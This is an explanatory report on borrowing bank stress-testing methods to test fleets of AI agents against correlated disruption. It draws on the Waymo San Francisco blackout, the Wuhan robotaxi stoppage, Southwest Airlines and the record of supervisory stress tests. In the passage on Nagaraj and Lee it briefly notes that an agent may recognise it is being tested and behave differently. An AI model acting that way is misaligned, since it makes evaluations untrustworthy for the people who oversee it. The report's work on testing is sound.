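# Testing AI agents against rare, correlated disruption: methods from bank stress testing

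## Why tests of typical days miss correlated disruption

An AI agent is an AI system that acts over several steps, through software tools or in the physical world, to complete a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, process payments and drive taxis. An operator's fleet is all the agents it runs at the same time.

Most tests that operators run before trusting an agent with real work are typical-day tests, which use tasks and conditions from ordinary operation and have a program or a person score each task separately. They measure how well an agent does its job when everything around it works. They give much less information about a correlated disruption, a period in which several things go wrong together because they share a cause or make one another worse. For example, a power failure at a data centre might disable two of the agents' tools, while customers who cannot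 get through try again and agents across the fleet ask the same few people for help. Banks have long had a version of this problem, and their supervisors use stress testing to look for it.

### What an agent evaluation measures

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the AI company Anthropic, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and a criterion for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and a collection of tasks is a suite. The agent works in an environment, such as a copy of an airline's booking system with made-up passengers. When the agent stops, a grader (code, a second AI model or a human) checks the result. The agent may report "Your flight has been booked", but the trial succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

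The tester then averages the results, so an agent that passes 190 tasks out of 200 has a success rate of 95%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this mean as the dominant way to evaluate agents. It is attractive because it is one number that anyone can compare across agents. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) calls mean success, taken alone, the least informative form of evidence, partly because it hides how failures depend on one another and how severe they are.

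The 95% can be read as a forecast of how the agent will perform in service only if the tasks resemble ordinary use, their results are independent of one another, and there is always enough capacity. These assumptions are roughly true on most days.

### Tasks drawn from ordinary use

Suppose, with invented numbers, that disruption takes up 0.3% of a fleet's operating time, or about 26 hours a year. The operator builds a test suite by picking 200 moments at random from the past year and copying a task from each. Each pick has a 0.997 probability of missing the disruption, so the probability that the suite contains no task from those 26 hours is 0.997^200, or about 55%.

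A bigger suite is of limited help. The operator would need about 1,000 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one from the disruption, and one task is far too few to estimate a failure rate. Failures during the disruption would also barely change the average. An agent that passes 95% of ordinary tasks and fails every task during the disruption still has a true overall success rate of 94.7%.

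Sampling by task instead of by time makes a test somewhat more likely to include disrupted tasks, because work may pile up during a disruption. If tasks arrive at three times the usual rate during the disruption, disrupted tasks make up about 0.9% of the year's total. But copying a sampled task into a clean environment, where every tool works, removes the disruption. A customer's request to change a flight, for example, reads the same on a bad day as on a good one.

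Reliability engineers call the mix of demands that a system meets in service its operational profile. Even a test suite that matched this profile perfectly would contain very little disruption, because disruption is rare. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet write down such a profile for agents, which may meet web pages and tools that nobody listed in advance. Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on the conditions where the risk lies, since random testing may rarely reach them. Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures partly does this, but it covers only failures that have already happened and makes each one a separate case.

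### Failures that share a cause

An agent at another invented company needs three tools: a customer database, a payment service and a messaging system. Each is down 1% of the time. If the outages are independent, all three are down together for 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or one hour in a million. That is one hour every 114 years, which hardly anyone would plan for.

Now suppose that half of each tool's outages come from one shared cause, because all three run in the same data centre. All three are then down together at least 0.5% of the time, which is about 44 hours a year and 5,000 times as often as if their outages were independent. An engineer who checks each tool's records separately sees no difference between the two cases, because each tool is still down 1% of the time.

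Some testers use fault injection, deliberately making a component fail, slow down or return wrong data. The faults may still be independent of one another. Rabanser and colleagues give each tool call a separate 20% chance of a fault, and *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejects each call with a fixed probability of 10% or 30%. An agent can often get past such faults by retrying, but during a six-hour outage retries fail and add to the traffic.

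Agents can share a cause of failure too. If a whole fleet runs on the same AI model, a situation that defeats one agent is likely to defeat the others. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) treat the shared model as a common exposure that adding agents does not reduce. The two are Federal Reserve economists giving their own views in a preliminary paper. Their argument is mathematical and its numbers are illustrative, so it shows that such an exposure can exist but not how large it is in any real fleet. Pan and colleagues cite experimental evidence that failures among agents built on the same model were so strongly correlated that multiplying the agents' separate reliabilities was no longer valid.

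An average success rate doesn't show whether failures are spread out or happen all at once. Two fleets of agents could each receive 3,000 tasks an hour and succeed at 95% of them over the year. The first fails at 150 tasks every hour, and staff fix these as they occur. The second fails at all 3,000 tasks in one hour out of every twenty and makes no mistakes in the rest. Only the second fleet needs an emergency plan, but both have the same average.

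In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009), a speech by the Bank of England's director for financial stability, points out that if daily losses followed a normal distribution, even a loss of 7.26 standard deviations would occur about once in 13.7 billion years, roughly the age of the universe. The bank's losses therefore showed that the assumed distribution was wrong. Nagaraj and Lee explain that in loan portfolios, one common factor behind many separate losses is enough to make extreme totals much more frequent, which is why individually small risks in a portfolio can fail together.

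### Capacity that never runs short

A task that runs alone never waits in a queue, hits a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a service accepts in a given time), or competes for a person's attention. In deployment, all three depend on load, which is the rate at which work arrives relative to the capacity to handle it.

Human staff may well be the first capacity to run out. An escalation is an agent's request that a person decide or take over. Pan and colleagues argue that an agent behaves reliably when it finds its reasoning incomplete and escalates instead of inventing a conclusion, and that testers should count this as a success. That seems right for a single task. But a fleet (the numbers are again invented) might receive 3,000 tasks an hour and escalate 2% of them, which makes 60 requests an hour. Ten staff who can each handle 12 requests an hour have a combined capacity of 120, so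 they would be busy half the time.

Suppose a disruption then doubles the arriving work and raises the share that agents escalate to 10%, sending 600 requests an hour to a team that can handle 120. After one hour, 480 requests are waiting, and the next one to join the queue will wait four hours. The fleet has failed, even though each escalation was correct and could pass a typical-day test. A robotaxi fleet in San Francisco had a similar problem during a citywide power cut in December 2025.

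Evaluators work hard to remove the effect of shared limits on scores. Anthropic advises starting each trial from a clean environment, because leftover files or exhausted memory can make several trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one model on one set of coding tasks and changed only the computing resources. The score rose by 6 percentage points between the tightest and the loosest setting. The engineers had also noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because services respond more slowly in heavy traffic. They recommend running public benchmarks on several days to average out the variation.

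A related convention is to leave a run unscored when the infrastructure fails. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, does this and excludes those runs from its scored-only analyses. It reports 11 such runs out of 2,073 in its additional experiments and none in its main one.

All of this is good practice for comparing two models, because a slow network should not favour either. But an operator preparing for correlated disruption can use slow services, exhausted memory and trials that fail together as early evidence of what the fleet will face. A test designed to cancel out these effects cannot measure how the agents respond to them.

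### Rare inputs, attacks and server tests

Testers already look for rare inputs, but their suites lack rare conditions. A rare input, such as a passenger with two passports or an instruction that contradicts itself, affects a single task, so a tester can add it to the suite and score it like any other task. A rare condition affects every task during a period of time, including ordinary ones, so adding more odd inputs to a suite will not reproduce it.

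*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists situations to test. Some depend on the input, such as when a payment agent should pause for approval because an amount exceeds its authority. Others involve failures of tools, data or networks, or delayed handoffs to humans. To test correlated disruption, these failures and delays still need to be made to happen together, to many agents, under load.

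Deliberate attack is a separate but related subject. Nagaraj and Lee regard an adaptive adversary as the dominant source of extreme harm from agents, and they may be right. An attacker studies the defences and changes plan, so last year's attacks are a poor guide to next year's, and the relevant measure of an attack is the resources it requires. A storm or a faulty software update does not adapt, but it can still disable a fleet of agents. The two subjects overlap when an attacker knocks out a shared service, because the agents then face much the same conditions as they would in an accidental outage.

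Capacity tests of servers come closer to testing correlated disruption. Engineers send a growing number of requests and record when responses slow down or fail. A simple test uses scripted requests, whereas agents choose how to respond to delays. An agent with a slow tool may try again, switch to another tool, ask a person or guess, and each choice shifts load somewhere else. Bank supervisors use the term "second-round effects" for further harm caused by how firms or people react to the first shock, and it applies equally well to agents. Rabanser and colleagues exclude availability from their study because it belongs to the serving infrastructure rather than the agent's behaviour. That is reasonable for their purpose, but server tests with scripted requests don't include agents, so neither approach shows how agents' decisions and scarce capacity affect each other.

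### Stress tests, and why banks are a useful source

In a stress test, the tester chooses a severe scenario and finds out what happens to the system. A scenario here means a specified set of conditions, including their size, timing and duration. In a reverse stress test, the tester starts with a failure and looks for plausible scenarios that would cause it. Both methods involve constructing a bad day instead of waiting for one to turn up in a random sample.

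In a reverse test, the tester must set a failure threshold, the measurable outcome that counts as failure, before the search begins. For the overloaded help desk, it might be 100 customers waiting longer than two hours. The tester also needs a measure of plausibility, which can be how likely a scenario is or how far it lies from ordinary conditions, given how those conditions move together. Three tools failing at once is fairly plausible if they share a data centre but much less so if they are unrelated, even if every tool has the same reliability record. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), the current guidelines from the international body of bank supervisors, describes suitable scenarios as "severe but plausible".

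Bank supervision is worth borrowing from partly because it deals with a similar problem. Loans that look safe one at a time can go bad together in a recession. The field also got this wrong in public and then had to change. In a speech, Haldane recounts a meeting at which officials asked bankers why their own stress tests were so mild. One of those present answered that staff had no incentive to run severe tests and show them to management, because in a shock that bad they would very likely lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs, and the authorities would have to step in anyway. A team eager to launch an agent could easily lack the incentive to run severe tests too.

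Supervisors wrote stress testing principles in 2009 to address weaknesses exposed by the financial crisis. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018), which replaced them, describes stress testing as a core tool for supervisors. Reverse stress tests are now routine enough to run on a large scale. The 2026 exercise included 110 banks, according to ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026).

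Nagaraj and Lee make the most direct case for applying reverse stress testing to agents. They argue that analysts usually cannot list an agent's dangerous scenarios in advance, which is when the method matters most. They also say that parts of the banking framework do not carry over. A bank can hold capital to absorb losses from any source, but an operator has no such reserve against an action that nobody can undo, and there is no common unit for adding up leaked records, mistaken payments and broken rules. Unlike a loan portfolio, an agent may also recognize that it is being tested (test awareness) and behave differently because of it.

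## What a citywide power cut did to a robotaxi fleet

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. At some point between noon and 11 PM, 829 driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove in the affected area. Waymo had designed them all to cross junctions with dead traffic lights, but many stopped in the road because they sent requests for confirmation faster than people at Waymo could answer them.

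### The afternoon and evening

The fullest accounts are two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on 30 January. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) followed two weeks later, written jointly with the police, the fire department and the 911 dispatch department. Neither party was neutral, since Waymo wanted no new rules after the power cut and the city wanted several. The city warned that its staff had been too busy to record every problem with a robotaxi, so its counts are probably low.

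| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | Some traffic signals are dark. Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble for the next few hours. | Waymo |
| 2:20 PM | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters have to move it. | SFMTA |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts calling cars back to the depot because its own facilities are losing power. | Waymo |
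| About 3 PM | 911 dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for first responders. | SFMTA |
| About 5 PM | Confirmation requests rise well above their normal volume, and answers slow down. | Waymo |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. | SFMTA |
| 5:32 PM | Fire crews leave for a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car blocks one unit, and at 5:53 PM a dispatcher is still on hold with the company. | SFMTA |
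| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars. | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 PM | Reports to the city about robotaxis reach their peak. | SFMTA |

The signals had been dark for about five hours before the confirmation requests became unmanageable. Waymo gave no reason for the delay in its filing. Sunset, just before 5 PM, and evening traffic, which was presumably building, may have contributed. A tester who switched off the signals and watched the fleet for as long as four hours might have found very little wrong.

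Suspending the service did not end the trouble quickly either, because it only stopped new rides. The cars still had to park or return to a depot through the same streets, and the power cut had reached some of Waymo's own buildings. Part of the later peak in complaints may be a reporting lag, since people tend to complain about a blocked street once it has been blocked for a while.

The city identified 42 incidents with a known location between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One Saturday is a limited baseline, but a sevenfold difference is hard to attribute to chance. In seven of the 42 incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

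The power cut overloaded the emergency services at the same time. Dispatchers took 3,978 emergency calls, about 40% more than on an average day, and calls to the fire department were up 58%. Most of the emergency calls were unrelated to robotaxis, but between about 3 PM and 8 PM dispatchers placed 31 calls to Waymo's hotline. These took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line. In the end the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

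### Why the cars stopped

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, so it halts and then goes when its turn comes. Sometimes it also escalates the decision by asking a remote assistant, a person working for Waymo, to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits in place for the answer. For a single car, this is a worthwhile precaution because the passenger loses only a little time and a person checks the car's decision at an unusual junction.

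According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, the company introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so the fleet did well if each junction is judged separately.

The trouble was that too many cars sent requests at once. Cars usually meet odd junctions at different times, so their requests to the assistants are spread out. In a blackout, hundreds of cars send requests for the same reason within a few hours, and one pool of people has to answer them all. The rule was harmless when requests were rare, and Waymo said afterwards that it was refining it to match the company's current scale.

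A car that waits in a traffic lane also obstructs other cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures from the day that some robotaxis were blocking others. Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent. Smith also openly speculated that the industry's methods for sorting and assigning requests are poor enough to cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo later confirmed in its blog post that there was a backlog, but did not say how it had managed the queue.

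The surge in remote-assistance requests also appears to have slowed answers on the hotline for first responders. Waymo gave this explanation at a city hearing on 2 March 2026, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. So when a car blocked an ambulance, the crew also faced a delay in reaching someone who could get the car moved. At the same hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars. Without that ratio, nobody outside the company can work out how small a blackout could have caused the same backlog.

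Waymo called the circumstances a novel challenge, and the scale may have been new, but the weak point was already known. Smith and a co-author, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. Waymo also had its own warning on 8 June 2025, when, according to the city, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

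### What the 1,593 stops mean

Waymo told the CPUC that its robotaxis made 1,593 stops, an average of just under two for each of the 829 cars that drove in the area. That figure does not show how many different cars stopped. SFCTA's account of the hearing describes over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, which cannot be right because only 829 drove in the area.

The commission counts a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car then drove on by itself. Someone retrieved the car in the remaining stops, about 63, and some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

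Waymo objects that the total overstates its effect on the streets, because many of the stops may have been unrelated to a dark signal. A car might have been waiting in a congested merge, reacting to an erratic driver or stopped behind another stationary vehicle. The company adds that only an expert's review of each stop could show whether the car needed the help it received.

These points are fair for any single stop, but they are a weaker reason to discount the total, because a robotaxi stopped behind a stationary vehicle may well be stopped behind another robotaxi. Excluding all such stops would leave out part of the harm the fleet caused to itself and to everyone behind it.

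A bigger problem is that the count leaves out how long each stop lasted. A two-minute pause and the obstruction that held up the ambulance each count as one stop, and both could fall within the 96% if the car eventually drove away. The city asked for the length and location of the stops to plan for the next emergency. Waymo treats the detailed data as confidential, and at the hearing it declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic.

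### Waymo's fixes and the July gridlock

Waymo made two changes aimed at the backlog. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, which should let staff act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that the cars there have more context and send fewer requests. The company told the supervisors that it had also increased training for hotline staff and set up a triage system for operational problems.

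Marking a region looks like a good remedy for power cuts, since the cars send fewer requests and Waymo doesn't need to find more staff at short notice. But the cars then make more decisions without a human check while the streets are unusually disorderly, and Waymo would need to test that they still make them safely. Marking a region also helps only with causes of disruption that somebody has anticipated.

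The next large failure had a different cause, and a blackout marker would not have helped. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for a fireworks display. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes how dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after the display, and some ran out of power and needed towing. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) covers a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that, according to reports, the manual overrides meant for public safety workers "did not work as designed".

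### What regulators have decided since

The city had asked the state to make robotaxi companies write general emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them and update them as the fleets grow. It also wanted companies to test the plans in tabletop exercises (in which staff talk through a scenario) and, where a city requests it, on the road. Scaling the plans to the fleet makes sense because if Waymo had run twice as many cars under the same rule, it would have faced roughly twice as many requests, on streets with no more room for stopped cars. Waymo replied that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address.

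The state has adopted parts of what the city wanted. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the new rules. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an emergency zone, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. They must also report when vehicles become immobilized, and the department can limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it. Digital Policy Alert dates the emergency provisions to 1 July 2026, three days before the fireworks. The 30-second limit is a clear standard, and Waymo plainly missed it in December. Only a test under load would show whether a company can meet it when many dispatchers call at once.

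The legislature also passed SB 1246, which takes effect in July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), manufacturers will need enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote-assistance sessions. In a fleetwide failure, they will have to tell local authorities immediately where their cars are. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that a company can be fined up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician.

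An earlier version of the bill would have required one remote staff member for every three cars. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that this ratio doesn't account for how often cars request help. That objection is correct and is the main lesson of the blackout. But a request rate measured on quiet days would have been just as misleading during the December blackout. Planning for the maximum number of simultaneous sessions comes closer to addressing the problem, but a fleet needs enough staff to answer the calls as well as the capacity to carry them.

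The CPUC has done less. Its staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of California on 14 August in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), after asking the company how it protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the San Francisco blackout. Staff ruled that the agency's arguments were outside the scope of their review and that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the motor vehicle department. The following month, a commissioner proposed the rules in CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which cover topics such as airports, permit reinstatement and new vehicle designs, but not emergency plans.

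Waymo has also started to avoid some disruptions by pausing service in advance. In November 2026 it agreed to pause its San Francisco service before heavy rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). This is sensible when a disruption is forecast, but it can't be done for unexpected events such as a substation fire.

### Wuhan and Southwest Airlines

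On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 PM and attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police knew of no injuries. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, cites media reports of at least 100 affected cars. One passenger, whose car stopped on an elevated ring road, called customer service repeatedly but got no answer. The trip took nearly two hours instead of the usual 20 minutes.

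Baidu had given no public explanation when Wang's article appeared. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought it more likely that the cars had lost contact with the company's central systems than that the driving software had failed. If so, the cars in Wuhan depended on a shared communication link, much as the cars in San Francisco depended on a shared group of people. Human help also ran short in Wuhan, but because the cars had stopped. Zhu said that stranded cars should ideally pull over to the roadside. Similarly, Smith writes of San Francisco that a car arguably doesn't qualify as fully driverless if it pauses in an active lane to wait for help when a human driver would not.

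Southwest Airlines had a comparable collapse in December 2022 that did not involve AI agents. A winter storm forced airlines across the United States to cancel flights, which left many of Southwest's crews in the wrong cities. Andrew Watterson, the airline's chief operating officer, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that late cancellations had come faster than its process for reassigning crews could handle. Other airlines recovered within days while Southwest kept cancelling. The US Department of Transportation counted 16,900 cancelled flights and more than two million stranded passengers. It found that Southwest had failed to give customers adequate help, and imposed a $140 million penalty a year after the collapse.

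### What a test would have needed to contain

None of these systems was a fleet of language-model agents, such as those that answer customers or write code. A stalled software agent does not block an ambulance, and an operator can usually pause a thousand of them remotely. A robotaxi waits when it gets no answer, but a language-model agent may retry, and the repeated requests can prolong an overload after its original cause has gone.

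The arrangement behind the San Francisco failure carries over to other AI agents. Copies of one agent follow the same cautious rule, which sends hard cases to a limited group of people, and a single event makes many cases hard at once. A fleet of payment agents that asks for approval whenever a fraud check is unavailable has this structure. The operator also needs to know what an agent does while it waits for an answer and what it holds up, which in a payment system might be a customer's money.

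To reveal the San Francisco failure, a test would have needed to simulate several hundred cars sharing a realistically sized pool of remote assistants, with answers slowing as requests built up. The failure would not appear if every car got a prompt answer, as a car tested alone would. The test would also have needed traffic signals that stayed dark over a large area from midday into the evening, cars that could block one another, depots without power, and dispatchers calling the hotline. Running the same scenario with different fleet sizes would then show roughly how large a fleet can get before the confirmation rule stops working.

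If Zhu is right about the cause, the Wuhan failure would have been easier to find. Testers could have cut the connection to one car to see whether it pulled over or stopped in its lane. They would have had to cut the connection to every car at once, with passengers calling for help, to find out that customer service could not cope.

Southwest's planners would have needed to simulate a storm that kept causing cancellations while schedulers were still dealing with the previous round. A test with one large batch of cancellations followed by a quiet period would have given the schedulers time to catch up, which they did not have in December 2022.

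## How bank supervisors run stress tests, and their record

A test could have caught the San Francisco failure only if someone had thought to include a long blackout. Bank supervisors in the United States have had to make a similar choice about what to test every year since 2011. In an ordinary supervisory stress test, they pick one severe scenario, apply it to every large bank and work out how much capital each bank would have left at the worst point.

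Stress testing helped calm a banking panic in 2009. Supervisors have also passed institutions that governments had to rescue within months.

### The capital ratio

A bank funds its loans partly with deposits and other borrowing and partly with shareholders' money, called capital. Losses come out of capital first, so depositors are safe as long as enough of it remains.

The main measure is the common equity tier 1 ratio, called the capital ratio from here on:

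capital ratio = common equity tier 1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Common equity tier 1 is the strictest definition of capital, mostly common shares and retained profits. Risk-weighted assets are the total of a bank's assets after each is weighted by its risk. Under the standard American rules, $100 lent to a company usually counts as $100, an ordinary mortgage of $100 as $50, and cash as nothing. A hypothetical bank with $60 billion of company loans, $60 billion of mortgages and $10 billion of cash therefore has risk-weighted assets of $90 billion. If its capital is $9 billion, its ratio is 10%. A loss of $2.7 billion would cut the ratio to about 7%, still above the legal minimum of 4.5%.

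### The 2026 test, step by step

On 4 February the Federal Reserve (2026) published its scenario, a severe global recession with a slump in property and corporate debt, and warned that it was not a forecast. Its main figures, next to those of the year before, were:

| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in GDP | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
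| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
| Three-month interest rate | falls to 0.1% | falls to 0.1% |
| Ten-year interest rate | falls to 1.0% | falls to 2.3% |

Unemployment peaks at 10% in both years because the Fed's rules for designing scenarios don't allow a lower peak. The scenario therefore has a bigger rise in unemployment when the actual economy is doing well, which is when borrowers look safer than they are.

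The Fed then feeds data from each bank into its own models and projects income and losses over nine quarters. According to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*, the 32 banks in the test would lose $708 billion, including $203 billion on credit cards. The projected losses equal 17.1% of the banks' credit card lending and 1.5% of their ordinary mortgages. The banks would earn $719 billion before losses. Setting money aside for bad loans and deducting other losses would leave them $1.2 billion before tax.

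So the banks roughly break even over the nine quarters, and their combined capital ratio ends at 12.7%, close to the 12.8% it started at. But losses exceed income early on, so the ratio falls to a low of 11.2% in the fourth quarter. Supervisors compare the lowest point with the required minimum, because a bank can fail before its capital recovers. An agent evaluator who recorded the backlog only at midnight would similarly miss a failure at its 7 PM peak.

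All 32 banks stayed above 4.5%, and the lowest was First Citizens, at 6.7%. The combined fall was 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 and 2.8 points in the two previous tests (American Banker, *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*), although the set of banks changes from year to year. The Federal Reserve (2026) attributes the smaller fall partly to banks having earned more interest in 2025, because its models project higher income in a recession when recent income has been high. This is a questionable feature of a stress test, because a good year raises the income projected for the hypothetical recession. After the results, Vigna (2026) wondered in *Stress testing the stress tests* whether the tests are stressful enough.

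### What happens to a bank after the test

Since 2020, the test result has normally set part of each bank's capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%. First Citizens' ratio fell by 4.5 points, from 11.2% to 6.7%. Under the normal rule, it would need a 4.5% minimum plus a 4.5% buffer, or 9%, before counting dividends. A bank that drops below its requirement faces limits on payments to shareholders and on executives' bonuses.

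None of this happened in 2026, because the Fed had voted in February to leave the buffers unchanged until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, dissented, objecting that the Fed was holding requirements at outdated levels when it could have used a current test (Barr 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*).

### The 2009 exercise

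By early 2009, investors did not know how much American banks would lose on mortgages, and many assumed the worst. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve designed a test of the 19 largest banks. Barr (2025), who worked at the Treasury at the time, describes in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* how supervisors assumed a deeper recession than forecasters expected, projected each bank's losses and published the results bank by bank. Ten of the 19 had to raise a total of $75 billion within six months.

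Nine of the ten raised private money. The tenth, the car-loan company GMAC (now Ally), took additional money from the Treasury. Bank shares recovered after the results came out in May, and the cost of insuring against a large bank's default fell back to its level from before the worst of the crisis.

Other things were happening that spring, so the recovery alone is weak evidence. For *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010), Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied how bank shares moved when the results came out. Investors had already largely worked out which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. Shares fell further at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected. The economists concluded that the test helped to end the panic by giving investors information they lacked.

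The severity of the scenario probably mattered less. The "more adverse" case assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009, below the actual 9.3%. Barr gives much of the credit to the government's promise of capital for any bank that could not raise its own. Supervisors could publish bad news about a bank because they also had a way to deal with it. An operator that discovers a dangerous weakness in its fleet of agents the week before launch, with no money or time to fix it, has a much harder time being honest about it.

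The longer record is also favourable, though harder to interpret. In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Cook (2026) credits the tests with making large banks more resilient. Their capital ratios have risen from roughly 5% to 12% or more since the crisis. But international rules on bank capital became much stricter over the same years, so nobody can say exactly how much of the rise is due to testing.

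### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: an old model and a mild scenario

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders and guarantee them. From 2002 their regulator required them to hold enough capital to survive a ten-year stress test. Both were still passing it a few months before the government took control of them in September 2008. They eventually drew about $190 billion from the Treasury.

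Frame, Gerardi and Willen examined the test in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), focusing on how it handled 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. They found two faults. The regulator never updated the model's structure or estimates while the rule was in force, even though mortgage lending changed greatly in those years. The scenario's fall in house prices was also too mild. Each fault alone led to a large underestimate of losses.

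The model was part of a published regulation, so changing it required a formal public comment process. Barr uses the case to warn about what happens when a test becomes formulaic. The warning is reasonable, but publication can't be the whole explanation, because the regulator could have proposed new estimates at any time and did not.

### Dexia: a scenario without a run

In July 2011 the European Banking Authority published stress tests of 90 banks. Dexia, a French-Belgian lender, passed with a capital ratio of 10.4% in the adverse scenario, where 5% was required. It collapsed in October. Belgium bought its Belgian retail business for €4 billion, and three governments agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the remaining group's borrowing.

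Dexia had made long-term loans, many to local governments, and funded them with short-term borrowing that it had to keep renewing. Lenders stopped renewing that borrowing when they became worried about Dexia's holdings of Greek and other government debt.

The scenario was mainly at fault because it did not include a government default or a sudden loss of funding. The authority also used the wrong measure for this bank. A capital ratio compares losses with shareholders' money and doesn't measure whether a bank has enough cash to repay its debts as they fall due, so Dexia could have passed a test with a far deeper recession and still run out of cash.

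### Silicon Valley Bank: no test, and the wrong scenario

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. At the end of that year, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, nearly as much as its total equity of about $16 billion. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning.

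The Fed had never put Silicon Valley Bank through its supervisory stress test. The bank grew from $71 billion of assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, and in 2021 it entered Category IV, the category for the smallest of the large banks. Category IV banks generally take the test every other year (Federal Reserve, 2026), and new entrants also had a transition period, so the bank's first test would have been in 2024. It would probably have been tested sooner under the rules in force before 2018, which applied to banks with at least $50 billion of assets.

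The immediate fault was therefore that the stress test did not cover Silicon Valley Bank. But the 2022 test probably would not have caught the problem anyway. The Fed's scenario that year had short-term rates staying near zero and long-term rates falling, and bonds gain value when rates fall. A bank of this size could also leave unrealized losses on its bonds out of its capital ratio.

Silicon Valley Bank had to run its own tests of whether it had enough cash, and it failed them. The failures were a correct warning, but the Fed's review of the collapse, published in April 2023, found that managers had responded by changing the tests' assumptions to make the risks look smaller instead of fully dealing with them.

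Three years later, interest rates still fall in the Fed's main scenario. The Fed has tried others, including one with high inflation and a weak economy, but these don't affect capital requirements.

### The dispute over publishing the models

People disagree about how much banks should know before the test, but few object to publishing the results. For years the Fed published its scenario and described its models, but not in full detail. In December 2024 banking associations sued, arguing that the Fed should publish drafts of the scenario and the models and invite comments.

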